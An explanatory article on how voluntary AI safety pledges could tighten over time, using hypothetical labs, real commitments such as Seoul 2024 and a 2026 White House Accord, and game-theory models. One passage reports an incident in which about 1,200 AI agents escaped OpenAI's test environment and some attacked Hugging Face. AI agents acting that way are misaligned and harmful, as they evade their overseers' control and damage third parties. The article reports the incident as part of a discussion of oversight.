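# Ratcheting targets and peer reporting in voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers

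## How a voluntary pledge can be built to tighten over time

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time, have made many pledges since 2023, some on their own and some jointly when governments prompted them. Their promises include testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing how they manage the risks. These companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and no single regulator has authority over all of them.

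Some of the pledges include a timetable, with a review in a year's time, a target for a later date, or a round of reports to the other signatories. The timetable is meant to let a promise weak enough for rivals to sign grow into a strong one that they would have refused at first. The best-known design of this kind is pledge-and-review, in which each party sets its own pledge and the parties compare and renew all the pledges at fixed intervals, as states do under the Paris Agreement on climate change.

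### The temptation to free ride

Safety measures cost AI developers money and can delay their releases. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, says that a careful company spends money on better data, more testing and research into social effects, and sometimes decides not to build a lucrative product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer who delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

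Much of the benefit of a lab's restraint goes to other people. Askell and her co-authors use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Sound brakes protect pedestrians and other drivers as well as Volkswagen's customers. Similarly, a lab that stops its model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects many people who will never be its customers, including the staff of rival labs. Each lab therefore benefits from the others' restraint and can free ride by exercising none itself. The labs have a collective action problem if all would be better off holding back together but each thinks it is in its own interest not to.

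Anthropic now describes its own position in these terms, arguing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might end up less safe. The argument has some merit, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not pause alone.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this temptation has limits. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts award damages, and regulators set minimum standards, which is probably why drug companies do not compete by cutting safety. Being first is also not always an advantage, since latecomers can copy. But buyers can hardly judge the safety of an AI model, and much of the harm may fall on third parties, so these pressures look weaker here than in older industries. The paper explicitly analyzes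 the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

It also lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, a large shared gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, a small gain from cheating, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. Pledge design can plausibly help create three of these. Reports build trust, small steps limit a cooperative lab's potential loss, and penalties reduce the gain from cheating.

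A company can take part without being selfless. It may be a conditional cooperator, willing to contribute as long as it sees others contributing. Anthropic makes a conditional promise of this kind in an appendix to its policy. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay its own development until it can do so. Anthropic acknowledges in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds. Such a promise is of little use unless the labs can see what the others are doing.

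### Three labs, three rules

Three hypothetical labs each promise to spend a share of their computing power ("compute") on safety testing. Labs A and B promise 5%, and lab C promises 2%. They agree to meet again after a year. The rule they wrote down determines what they owe one another at that meeting.

If the labs wrote only a review clause, they would agree to reconsider a commitment at a set date or after a set event, but not to tighten it. A and B now see that C got away with 2%. They may shame C into offering 4%, or they may decide that 5% was generous and drop to 3%. Either way, all three labs will have honoured the clause, because they promised only to hold the review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, gives a reason to expect the drop: rivals can gain an advantage by spending less on safety, so competition pushes commitments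 down over time. This argument rests on incentives rather than measurement, but it is reason enough not to assume that a review will tighten a commitment.

Suppose instead that they promised 8% by the end of the third year, on the way to 15% by the end of the sixth. The 8% is an interim target, a dated, checkable step towards a later, larger target. It sets the direction and size of the change, since A and B must add 3 percentage points and C must add 6. But it applies only at the deadline, so at the one-year meeting A can report 4% and truthfully say that nothing is due yet. A lab could also reach 8% in the last month of year three and fall back the month after. If the labs may amend the target, C will be the first to ask for more time because it has the furthest to go.

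Under a no-lowering rule, or ratchet, each new pledge must be at least as demanding as the last. If A raises its pledge from 5% to 6%, it cannot later go below 6%. But A may also repeat 5% forever, because a ratchet does not require any increase. The rule also gives a lab that is unsure what it can manage next year a reason to start low, so B might pledge 4% when it could have managed 6%. For the same reason, C's 2% looks more prudent than it did under the other rules, where it seemed stingy.

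| Rule | Lowest pledges allowed at the one-year review (A, B, C) | What the labs owe later | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause only | 0%, 0%, 0% | Nothing more | Failing to hold the review |
| 8% by the end of year three | 0%, 0%, 0% | 8% at every lab on that date | Less than 8% on that date |
| No lowering | 5%, 5%, 2% | At least the previous pledge, at every renewal | A new pledge below the last one |

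The rules work better together because a target requires the labs to improve, a ratchet stops them from lowering or postponing the target, and a review gives them an occasion to look at the figures.

Real pledges tend to contain softer versions of these parts. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself on and does not regard as hard commitments. It promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot reach it. This is a weak ratchet, because Anthropic promises only to try, and the promise covers only one reason for lowering a goal. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the plans as fully subject to change and concludes that the whole arrangement depends on trust.

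According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method was to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such tricks. Anthropic reported the goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal had a definite deadline and a definite result, but Anthropic chose the goal, designed and ran the comparison, and announced the pass itself.

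### Ambition, compliance and effect

A company can keep a pledge that changes nothing. Ambition is how much a pledge demands compared with what the company would have done anyway. Compliance is whether the company did what it pledged, however little that was. Effect is the difference the pledge made.

Before the pledge, the three hypothetical labs spent different shares of their compute on safety testing: A spent 3%, B 6% and C 0.5%. A year later, A spends the 5% it promised, B still spends 6% against a promise of 5%, and C spends 1.5% against a promise of 2%. On a compliance scorecard, A and B would pass and C would fail. Yet B's pledge had no effect, because B was already doing more than it promised, while C missed its target but tripled the share of compute it spends on testing. Judging labs only by whether they kept their promises will therefore reward them for promising little.

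Ambition is harder to observe than compliance because nobody can see what a company would have done without the pledge. Company A might have raised the share of compute it spends on testing from 3% to 5% anyway because its models had become more worrying. More testing also doesn't necessarily reduce risk, since a lab can spend the extra compute on tests it expects to pass.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

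Few AI pledges involve a percentage. The most detailed ones are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the developers will do when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. OpenAI's framework has a "High" tier of capability, which calls for safeguards and security controls, and a "Critical" tier, at which the company is to halt further development until it meets a stricter standard.

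These documents are built from if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or development if it does not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gives an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The "if" is a model that could coach a malicious person with no special expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only where even a determined user would fail to get that advice, and must store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model.

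Unlike the three labs' percentages, if-then commitments tighten as models become more capable. The developer must have stronger protections in place at each capability threshold, without renegotiating the commitment. A company that expects to cross a threshold in two years also knows what it must have ready by then. This works only if the thresholds and matching protections stay fixed, and the company that wrote them can usually change them.

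Karnofsky also accepts escape clauses in early commitments. Such a clause lets a developer stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. This protects careful companies from being overtaken, but it also means that one serious competitor's refusal to commit can release the others from their pledges.

### Who checks

The three ways of checking a pledge differ in who collects the facts, who sees them and who can act on them.

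| | Who collects the facts | Who sees them | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The company itself | Whoever the company decides to tell | Staff, customers, press and governments, if they believe the account |
| Peer reporting | The pledging companies, or a body they govern | The other signatories, and the public if they agree to publish | Rivals, who can protest, expel a member or relax their own efforts |
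| Third-party audit | An outside body that does not compete with the company | The auditor, and others as far as the terms allow | The auditor can publish criticism; a penalty usually needs somebody else |

Peer reporting varies in strength. In a weak version, labs A, B and C send one another figures that each has compiled about itself, and no one verifies them. In a strong version, B's engineers inspect A's compute logs. Rivals make good inspectors in some respects, since they understand the technology and have a motive to catch cheating. But they also have a motive to overlook each other's lapses, and the lab under inspection has good reason to keep its trade secrets from them.

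Auditors avoid that conflict but have another, because someone has to choose and pay them. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and lets them publish their disagreements. But Anthropic selects them, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governance bodies. Anthropic must obtain a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the risk report omits important information. The policy also provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. It excludes substantive outcomes, so the review checks compliance but not effect, in the terms used above.

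### What a ratchet needs in order to work

A ratchet between rivals needs four things: a measurable quantity, a date, a way to see breaches and a cost of breaching.

The three labs' pledges were percentages, so they could check whether a new pledge was "at least as demanding" with arithmetic, but they would still have to agree on what counts as safety testing. If B began counting its ordinary quality checks, its share would rise with no change in what it does. Prose is much harder to compare, and safety frameworks are mostly prose, typically without explicit numerical limits on risk, as Bengio and colleagues observe. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, needed a written codebook just to decide which sentences were commitments. The codebook includes everything from "will" and "must" down to "may" and "consider". A company that replaces "we will test"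 with "we aim to test" is still talking about testing but commits to less, and a rule against lowering commitments has to catch that change to be effective.

Without a date, C can stay at 2% indefinitely and still say it is on the way to 8%. An if-then commitment replaces the date with an event, and somebody has to judge whether that event has happened. Karnofsky points out in his Carnegie Endowment primer that a model which seems to lack an ability may show it when testers rephrase the request or give the model more tools. He proposes a buffer, so that protections take effect when tests suggest the capability is near. A lab that writes, runs and interprets its own tests can still decide when those protections are due.

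People outside a company have to be able to see when it breaches its pledge. So far, this is largely not possible for safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

A penalty for breaking the pledge is probably the hardest of the four to supply. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a formal model of a technology race, finds that pledges lead to good outcomes provided that peers or an institution punish those who break them. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025) that a company can leave a voluntary commitment whenever it likes and face little immediate consequence. But he also notes that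 the public may be outraged, governments may step in, and courts deciding whether a company was negligent may look at what its competitors normally do, so a widely kept pledge can become a legal standard. Public and political pressure works only while people are paying attention, and a lawsuit usually has to wait until harm has occurred.

That leaves A and B to penalize C themselves. If C spends 2% on safety testing while they spend 5%, their most readily available penalty is to cut their own spending to 2%. C then loses its free ride, but if the three labs are the same size, their combined safety testing also falls by half.

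## What the joint AI pledges say about targets, reviews and reports

The joint pledges that real developers have signed since 2023 set no percentages like those of labs A, B and C, and few set dates. Governments arranged the three main ones: the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced in Seoul in 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three. In a fourth arrangement, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects reports from companies for the G7 countries. None of the four contains a ratchet. The Seoul commitments set one deadline, and the Accord had none until a meeting in December 2026 added some.

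### Eight promises without a date

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, lists eight promises. The companies would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and bring in independent experts to help. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise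 research on social risks, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders can check a few of these promises, such as whether a company publishes a report with a major new model. That report should cover the safety tests, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Other promises are nearly impossible to break. The promise to "prioritize research on societal risks" specifies no budget or headcount, so a company with two researchers on the subject could claim to have kept it.

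The July commitments also do not explain how red-teaming results should affect whether a company releases a model, as Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company could find a serious flaw, publish it and release the model the same day without breaking its red-teaming commitment.

The July version of the commitments covers models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", while the September version covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. Suppose lab C trails its rivals and trains a model that catches up with them without overtaking them. The July wording calls for nothing from C for that model, but the September wording calls for a report and a round of red-teaming, because the model is more powerful than anything C had built before. Neither version covers a cheaper model slightly weaker than the company's best,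 even if far more people use it. The texts also don't specify whether "current" means the day of signing or the day of each release. If it means the day of signing, the commitments cover more and more models as technology improves. If it means the day of each release, they cover only models that beat the previous best.

The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The September text allows any company to promise more, but it has no review clause and no provision for a company that wants to promise less.

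The companies did agree to a form of peer reporting. They promised to create or join a forum for shared safety standards, and Ee and O'Brien note that four of the first seven launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the July announcement. But the September text covers information about new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards. A company could share all of that without telling its rivals whether it had kept its own promises. The companies also didn't put anyone else in charge of checking. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the July commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

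The lack of a renewal date became awkward when the government changed. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop, in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments to the Biden administration. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The commitments didn't oblige the companies to answer, but a clause requiring each one to renew or withdraw by a set date would have.

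### One deadline and a licence to revise

In Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments from 16 organisations. Seven of them, including Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had not signed the White House text. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the wording of the Seoul commitments.

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how the company chose them, give specific examples and describe how the company would keep risks below them. If a company could not keep risks below the thresholds, it promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy the model at all. No other joint text contains a promise this strong. The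 promise is an if-then commitment of the kind that Karnofsky describes, and 16 organisations signed it.

It was easy to check whether a company had published its framework by the deadline, but harder to assess the content. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. Lab A might set its threshold at a model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, while Lab C might set its threshold at a model that designs the whole weapon unaided. Both would have met the deadline, though Lab A would have promised far more.

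The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve" because the science is young. A company that changes its approach must publish an update with its reasons, whether it raises a threshold or lowers it. Having to justify a retreat in public probably deters some retreats, especially blunt ones, but it does less to deter a company that has a plausible reason, such as pressure from competitors.

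In one paragraph of the Seoul text, the companies promised to "continually invest" in getting better at assessing risks, setting thresholds and reducing danger, and to take account of emerging best practice. But they named no amount, so any spending would satisfy the clause. They also promised to keep reviewing their internal governance but set no date. The text schedules no second round after the French summit, though pledge-and-review requires one.

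The Seoul signatories report to the public, except for details that would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. They should share more with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". They don't have to report to each other on whether they kept their pledges. The last of the eight numbered commitments requires each company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to judge its framework and whether the company follows it, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

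### A questionnaire for the G7

The G7 countries published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, in October 2023. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for it, a common questionnaire about how an organisation identifies risks, secures its models and governs itself. The OECD published the first answers in April 2025, including those of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and invites participants to update them every year.

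This is the only one of the joint arrangements with a recurring report in a common format, which lets readers compare companies with each other and from year to year. But the companies write the answers themselves and don't have to improve from one year to the next. Lab C could describe the same minimal safety testing each year and remain a participant in good standing. It could also choose not to take part. The G7 called the code a living document, which allows a stricter version but doesn't require one.

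### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's match

A company can also commit alone and hope that its rivals follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried this on 12 September 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety research could catch up. He worried that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors. He also pointed to an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

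Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems and training processes, much as if they were employees. The evaluators might come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They would check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents as they happen and judge the models independently. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks.
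2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that can break into software on its own at a certain rate would have to pass set safety checks before its developer could take it further. The companies might also limit computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.
3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, cooperate worldwide, with international inspections to verify that everyone complies.

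Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for an industry agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed Amodei's call the same day. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Altman had also promised to match the evaluator commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to anything.

Of the three steps, OpenAI matched the one that is easiest to take alone. Holland & Knight note that a company can bring in evaluators without coordinating with its competitors, whereas the second step would need government help to get past competition law. Going first also puts a lab at only a modest disadvantage, since it can host evaluators and still train models as large as its rivals'. Askell et al. listed a small loss for whoever cooperates alone among the conditions for cooperation.

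This is a single case, and it doesn't clearly show whether pledges spread. OpenAI's own agents had caused the July incident, so the company had reasons to invite outsiders in regardless of what Anthropic did. The promise is also open-ended. Holland & Knight's description of the first step includes no start date, no minimum period and no rule for what one company must do if another ends its evaluators' access. If OpenAI joined because Anthropic did, it might also leave if Anthropic left.

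### The Accord and its four layers

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, were not among them.

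The one-page Accord describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and in use. It looks especially at cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company corrects any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, a committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

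If a model in training breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the monitoring should raise an alarm. If the alarm comes two days late, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should test whether the monitoring would work next time. The board committee should then make sure management fixes it. But National Law Review points out that the Accord does not prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. If management wants to go ahead with a launch that is a week away, the Accord gives the directors no rule to cite.

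According to National Law Review, the Accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test, what it should report or whether anyone should publish the findings, and the government neither chooses nor approves the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies do not share an auditor or a testing method. Lab A could therefore give specialists six months of access to its systems while lab C paid a consultancy to read its policies for a week, and both could report that they had an external auditor.

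Five of the six companies had also signed in Seoul, so comparing the two texts shows whether the later pledge is at least as demanding as the earlier one. In some respects it is more demanding, because the Accord's signatories promise an outside check, where the Seoul signatories had only to explain whether they had one, and they give independent directors a defined job. But the Accord's four layers include no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, which was the core of the Seoul text. The Seoul commitments still apply to the companies that signed both, but a ratchet would have required them to include the promise to hold back a dangerous model in the new pledge as well.

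The Accord's commitment on embedded evaluators is also weaker than Amodei's proposal. He wanted outsiders with lasting, employee-like access who would report incidents as they happened. The six companies promised an "auditor or evaluator" but did not specify its access or how quickly it would report. They may have promised what they expected some law to require anyway, rather than Anthropic's pledge drawing in OpenAI and a weaker version then drawing in the others. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), finds echoes of new Californian laws on validating AI auditors and notes that many developers already had internal safety teams.

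### Meetings and penalties

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. This is the closest the Accord comes to a review clause, and the meetings could become a place for peer reporting. But the companies did not say how often they would meet, and the stated subject is future standards rather than each company's conduct since the last meeting, so a lab that had ignored its auditor could attend every meeting without having to disclose it. Crowell & Moring add that such meetings may raise competition concerns.

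The Accord contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they set no deadline for considering this. They also said they were committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

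Ordinary law might still punish a company that breaks its pledge. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for unfair or deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act against a listed company if its departure from a public commitment amounts to a material misrepresentation. The firm adds that customers may write the four layers into contracts, which could bind even companies that never signed the pledge.

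These risks depend on how definite the promise was. A company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor would be in obvious difficulty, whereas one that promised "robust" controls and built mediocre ones could dispute what "robust" means. The legal threat therefore gives companies a reason to keep their precise promises, but also to avoid making them.

### The December milestones

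The Accord had no deadlines for its first nine weeks. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House then issued a statement with dates for each of the four layers. The Singapore broadcaster CNA quotes the statement's main terms.

| What the companies are to do | By | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
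| Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" |

"Committed" and "will aim" come from the White House statement, while "agreed" is CNA's word. The weakest of these, "will aim", applies to the only step in which anyone examines whether a company has kept its side of the Accord, so a company whose committee has not met by February will not have broken a promise. The wording may be weaker here because executives cannot simply order independent directors to hold a meeting.

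The other four milestones are firmer, but they measure activity, and none of the dates applies to a finished audit. A company can sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and let the work begin in the spring. The January standards are vaguer still. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, quotes the same sentence as CNA, but its headline drops the word "internal", which makes the six appear to be introducing standards for the whole industry. "Minimum internal standards for internal controls" more naturally means that each company writes its own standards and decides its own minimum.

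The meeting still slightly supports the case for review. In September the companies had accepted four layers with no dates, and by December they had accepted deadlines for them, although nothing in the Accord required it. But the government attended the meeting, so it is poor evidence of what the companies would do if they met alone. According to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the company leaders and the chairs of the task force agreed on the dates.

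That task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may also add some pressure when the deadlines arrive. Crowell & Moring report that Trump announced it on 4 October and gave it 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which makes the report due around 1 February 2027, a day after the January milestones. One of the force's four leaders is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive business practices. He is well positioned to ask whether the auditors are in place, although the Accord does not require him to check.

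### The pledges compared

In the table, "none" means the pledge contains no such provision. For the evaluator pledges, it means there is no such provision in what Anthropic and OpenAI are reported to have promised.

| | Measurable target | Date | Review clause | No-lowering rule | Who receives reports | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | A public report with each major new model | None | None | None | The public | None |
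| Seoul commitments (2024) | A published safety framework with the company's own thresholds | February 2025 | Continuous review of internal governance, undated | None; a change requires published reasons | The public; home governments for some details | None |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | A completed questionnaire | Yearly updates, by invitation | The G7 may revise the code | None | The OECD, which publishes the answers | None |
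| Evaluator pledges (September 2026) | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | None | None | None | Evaluators see inside the company | None |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Four layers of control | None | Regular meetings on standards, no frequency | None | A committee of the company's board | None |
| December milestones (2026) | A team, an auditor, an announced process and minimum standards | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | A board committee reviews compliance, as an aim | None | The board committee; the public, for the announced process | None |

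None of the joint pledges forbids a company from lowering its targets. The Seoul commitments come closest, by requiring a company to explain a retreat. This makes the retreat visible and somewhat embarrassing, but a company that publishes its reasons has complied. The only schedules in the pledges are the deadlines in the Seoul commitments and the December milestones, and the reporting cycle in the Hiroshima framework.

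The January standards could start a ratchet if the companies published them and promised to make each later version at least as strict. The companies have reportedly not promised to do either. A company could therefore adopt its minimum standards on 31 January 2027, relax them the next day and still truthfully report that it had met the deadline.

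## What game theory says about pledges between rivals

None of the joint AI pledges includes a penalty for breaking it, so the main deterrent for a lab is how its rivals might respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives an exact condition under which that deterrent is enough to make a lab keep its pledge.

### When a pledge enforces itself

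Suppose labs A and B have promised to hold back each new model until they finish a set of safety tests. Every quarter, each lab either complies or cheats. If both comply, each earns 3. If one cheats alone, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both cheat, each earns 1. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab earns more that quarter by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both cheat than if both comply.

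If the labs met only once, both would cheat. Over many quarters, however, A can comply until it sees B cheat and then cheat for good, and B can do the same. Whether this threat works depends on five quantities:

- T is what a lab earns by cheating alone, here 5.
- R is what each lab earns when both comply, here 3.
- P is what each lab earns when both cheat, here 1.
- δ (delta) is the weight a lab puts on the next quarter compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, earning 100 next quarter is worth 90 now.
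- L is the number of quarters for which cheating goes unseen.

A lab that always complies earns R every quarter, which is worth R/(1−δ) today. A lab that cheats earns T for L quarters and P in every quarter after that, which is worth [T(1−δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1−δ) today. Complying is at least as good if R ≥ T(1−δ^L) + Pδ^L, which rearranges to:

δ^L ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The fraction divides what a cheating lab gains each quarter while nobody notices by how far its earnings fall once the other lab retaliates. With the payoffs above, it is 2/4, or 0.50. If the cheating is discovered after one quarter, δ must be at least 0.50. If discovery takes four quarters, δ must be at least 0.84, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.50.

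For a lab with a discount factor δ of 0.7, complying is worth 10. Cheating is worth about 7.3 if the rival notices after one quarter and 13.5 if it notices after four, so the lab would keep its pledge under quarterly reports but break it under annual ones.

Reporting helps only by shortening L. It doesn't make cheating less profitable or retaliation more painful. To shorten L, a report must be true and must cover compliance. The information companies promised to share under the 2023 White House commitments, such as news of emerging threats, would not shorten it. With annual reports, a lab can cheat the day after it files one, so the longest gap between reports matters more than the average gap.

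The condition rests on several assumptions, some of which fit AI developers poorly:

- The game has no known last round. If both labs knew that it would end in quarter 12, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in quarter 12. Neither would then have a reason to comply in quarter 11, and so on back to the start. A lab that merely expects the race to end soon has a low δ.
- Cheating brings no lasting lead. In this game the cheat's advantage disappears once its rival responds, but a lab that has secretly trained a better model still has the model.
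- After L quarters the other lab recognises cheating with certainty. If it can mistake an honest delay for a breach, permanent retaliation would destroy agreements that nobody had broken.
- There are only two labs. With three, A cannot punish C by cutting its own safety work without also hurting B.

Even when the condition holds, lasting compliance is possible but not guaranteed. If each lab expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, and that outcome is also stable.

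### Small steps and no way back

Labs that move gradually can limit what they lose if a rival cheats. Suppose labs A and B want to raise the share of compute they use for safety testing from 5% to 15%. If A goes straight to 15% and B stays at 5%, A has diverted ten percentage points of its compute and received nothing in return. If they climb one point at a time, and each checks the other's last step before taking the next, A has diverted only one point without a matching step when it finds out that B has stopped.

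The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that small steps, each depending on the one before, could build cooperation. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, trace the theory from Schelling through later work, including Marx and Matthews (2000) and Lockwood and Thomas (2002). This work shows that more frequent rounds can raise contributions to a shared good, especially when nobody can take a contribution back. That last condition seems to support a ratchet, because one party can safely respond to another's step if the other cannot undo it.

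But in the repeated game, the labs kept their pledges because each could threaten to weaken its own if the other cheated. A ratchet rules that out, so A can respond to cheating only by refusing to strengthen its pledge further.

This limits how far the labs can go. Suppose each point of testing one lab adds is worth 10 a quarter to the other, while the nth point costs the lab that adds it n a quarter. Both are best off at 10%, where the cost of one more point equals its value to the rival. When they have reached 9%, they are due to take the last step together. If B doesn't take it, B still benefits from A's step, which A can't reverse. B loses only the chance of further joint steps, and none are worth taking. So B stays at 9%, and A, expecting this, does too. The same reasoning then rules out the step before, and each earlier step in turn, so the labs never start on a fixed schedule with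 a known last step.

The labs can avoid the collapse if there is never a last step, for instance by making each increase a little smaller than the one before. But each lab then gives something up now to secure its rival's next step a quarter later. It will do so only while what it gives up is less than the discounted value of that next step, which is 10 times δ. With a δ of 0.84, the pledges stop rising at about 8.4%. Without the ratchet, the two labs could sustain the full 10%, because each could respond to cheating by dropping to zero.

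A ratchet may also make people more cautious at the start. Gallier and colleagues point out that conditional cooperators have reason to begin low because they cannot cut back later if others free ride. They simulated groups of four in which, on average, half the players were selfish and the rest were conditional cooperators. Without a ratchet, first-round contributions averaged 25 units out of 100. The ratchet raised total contributions only if players still started above about 10 units. The theory cannot predict where real people would start, so this has to be tested in experiments.

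### Where the size of a pledge comes from

The economist Bård Harstad (2018) studies how ambitious the parties' pledges will be, whereas the repeated game takes the pledges as given. His paper, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, models a procedure based on the Paris Agreement. Each party proposes only its own contribution, at the same time as the others. Everyone then sees the full list. If any party rejects it, they all start again after a delay. If everyone accepts, the pledges stand until the next round.

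If the parties know exactly how patient the others are, each pledges only what it would have done anyway. Suppose labs A, B and C expect pledges of 4% each, and A offers 3.9%. B and C could reject the list, but that would delay the whole agreement to recover a tenth of a percentage point. They accept, and A knows in advance that they will. B and C can trim their pledges for the same reason, and this can continue until the pledges reach zero.

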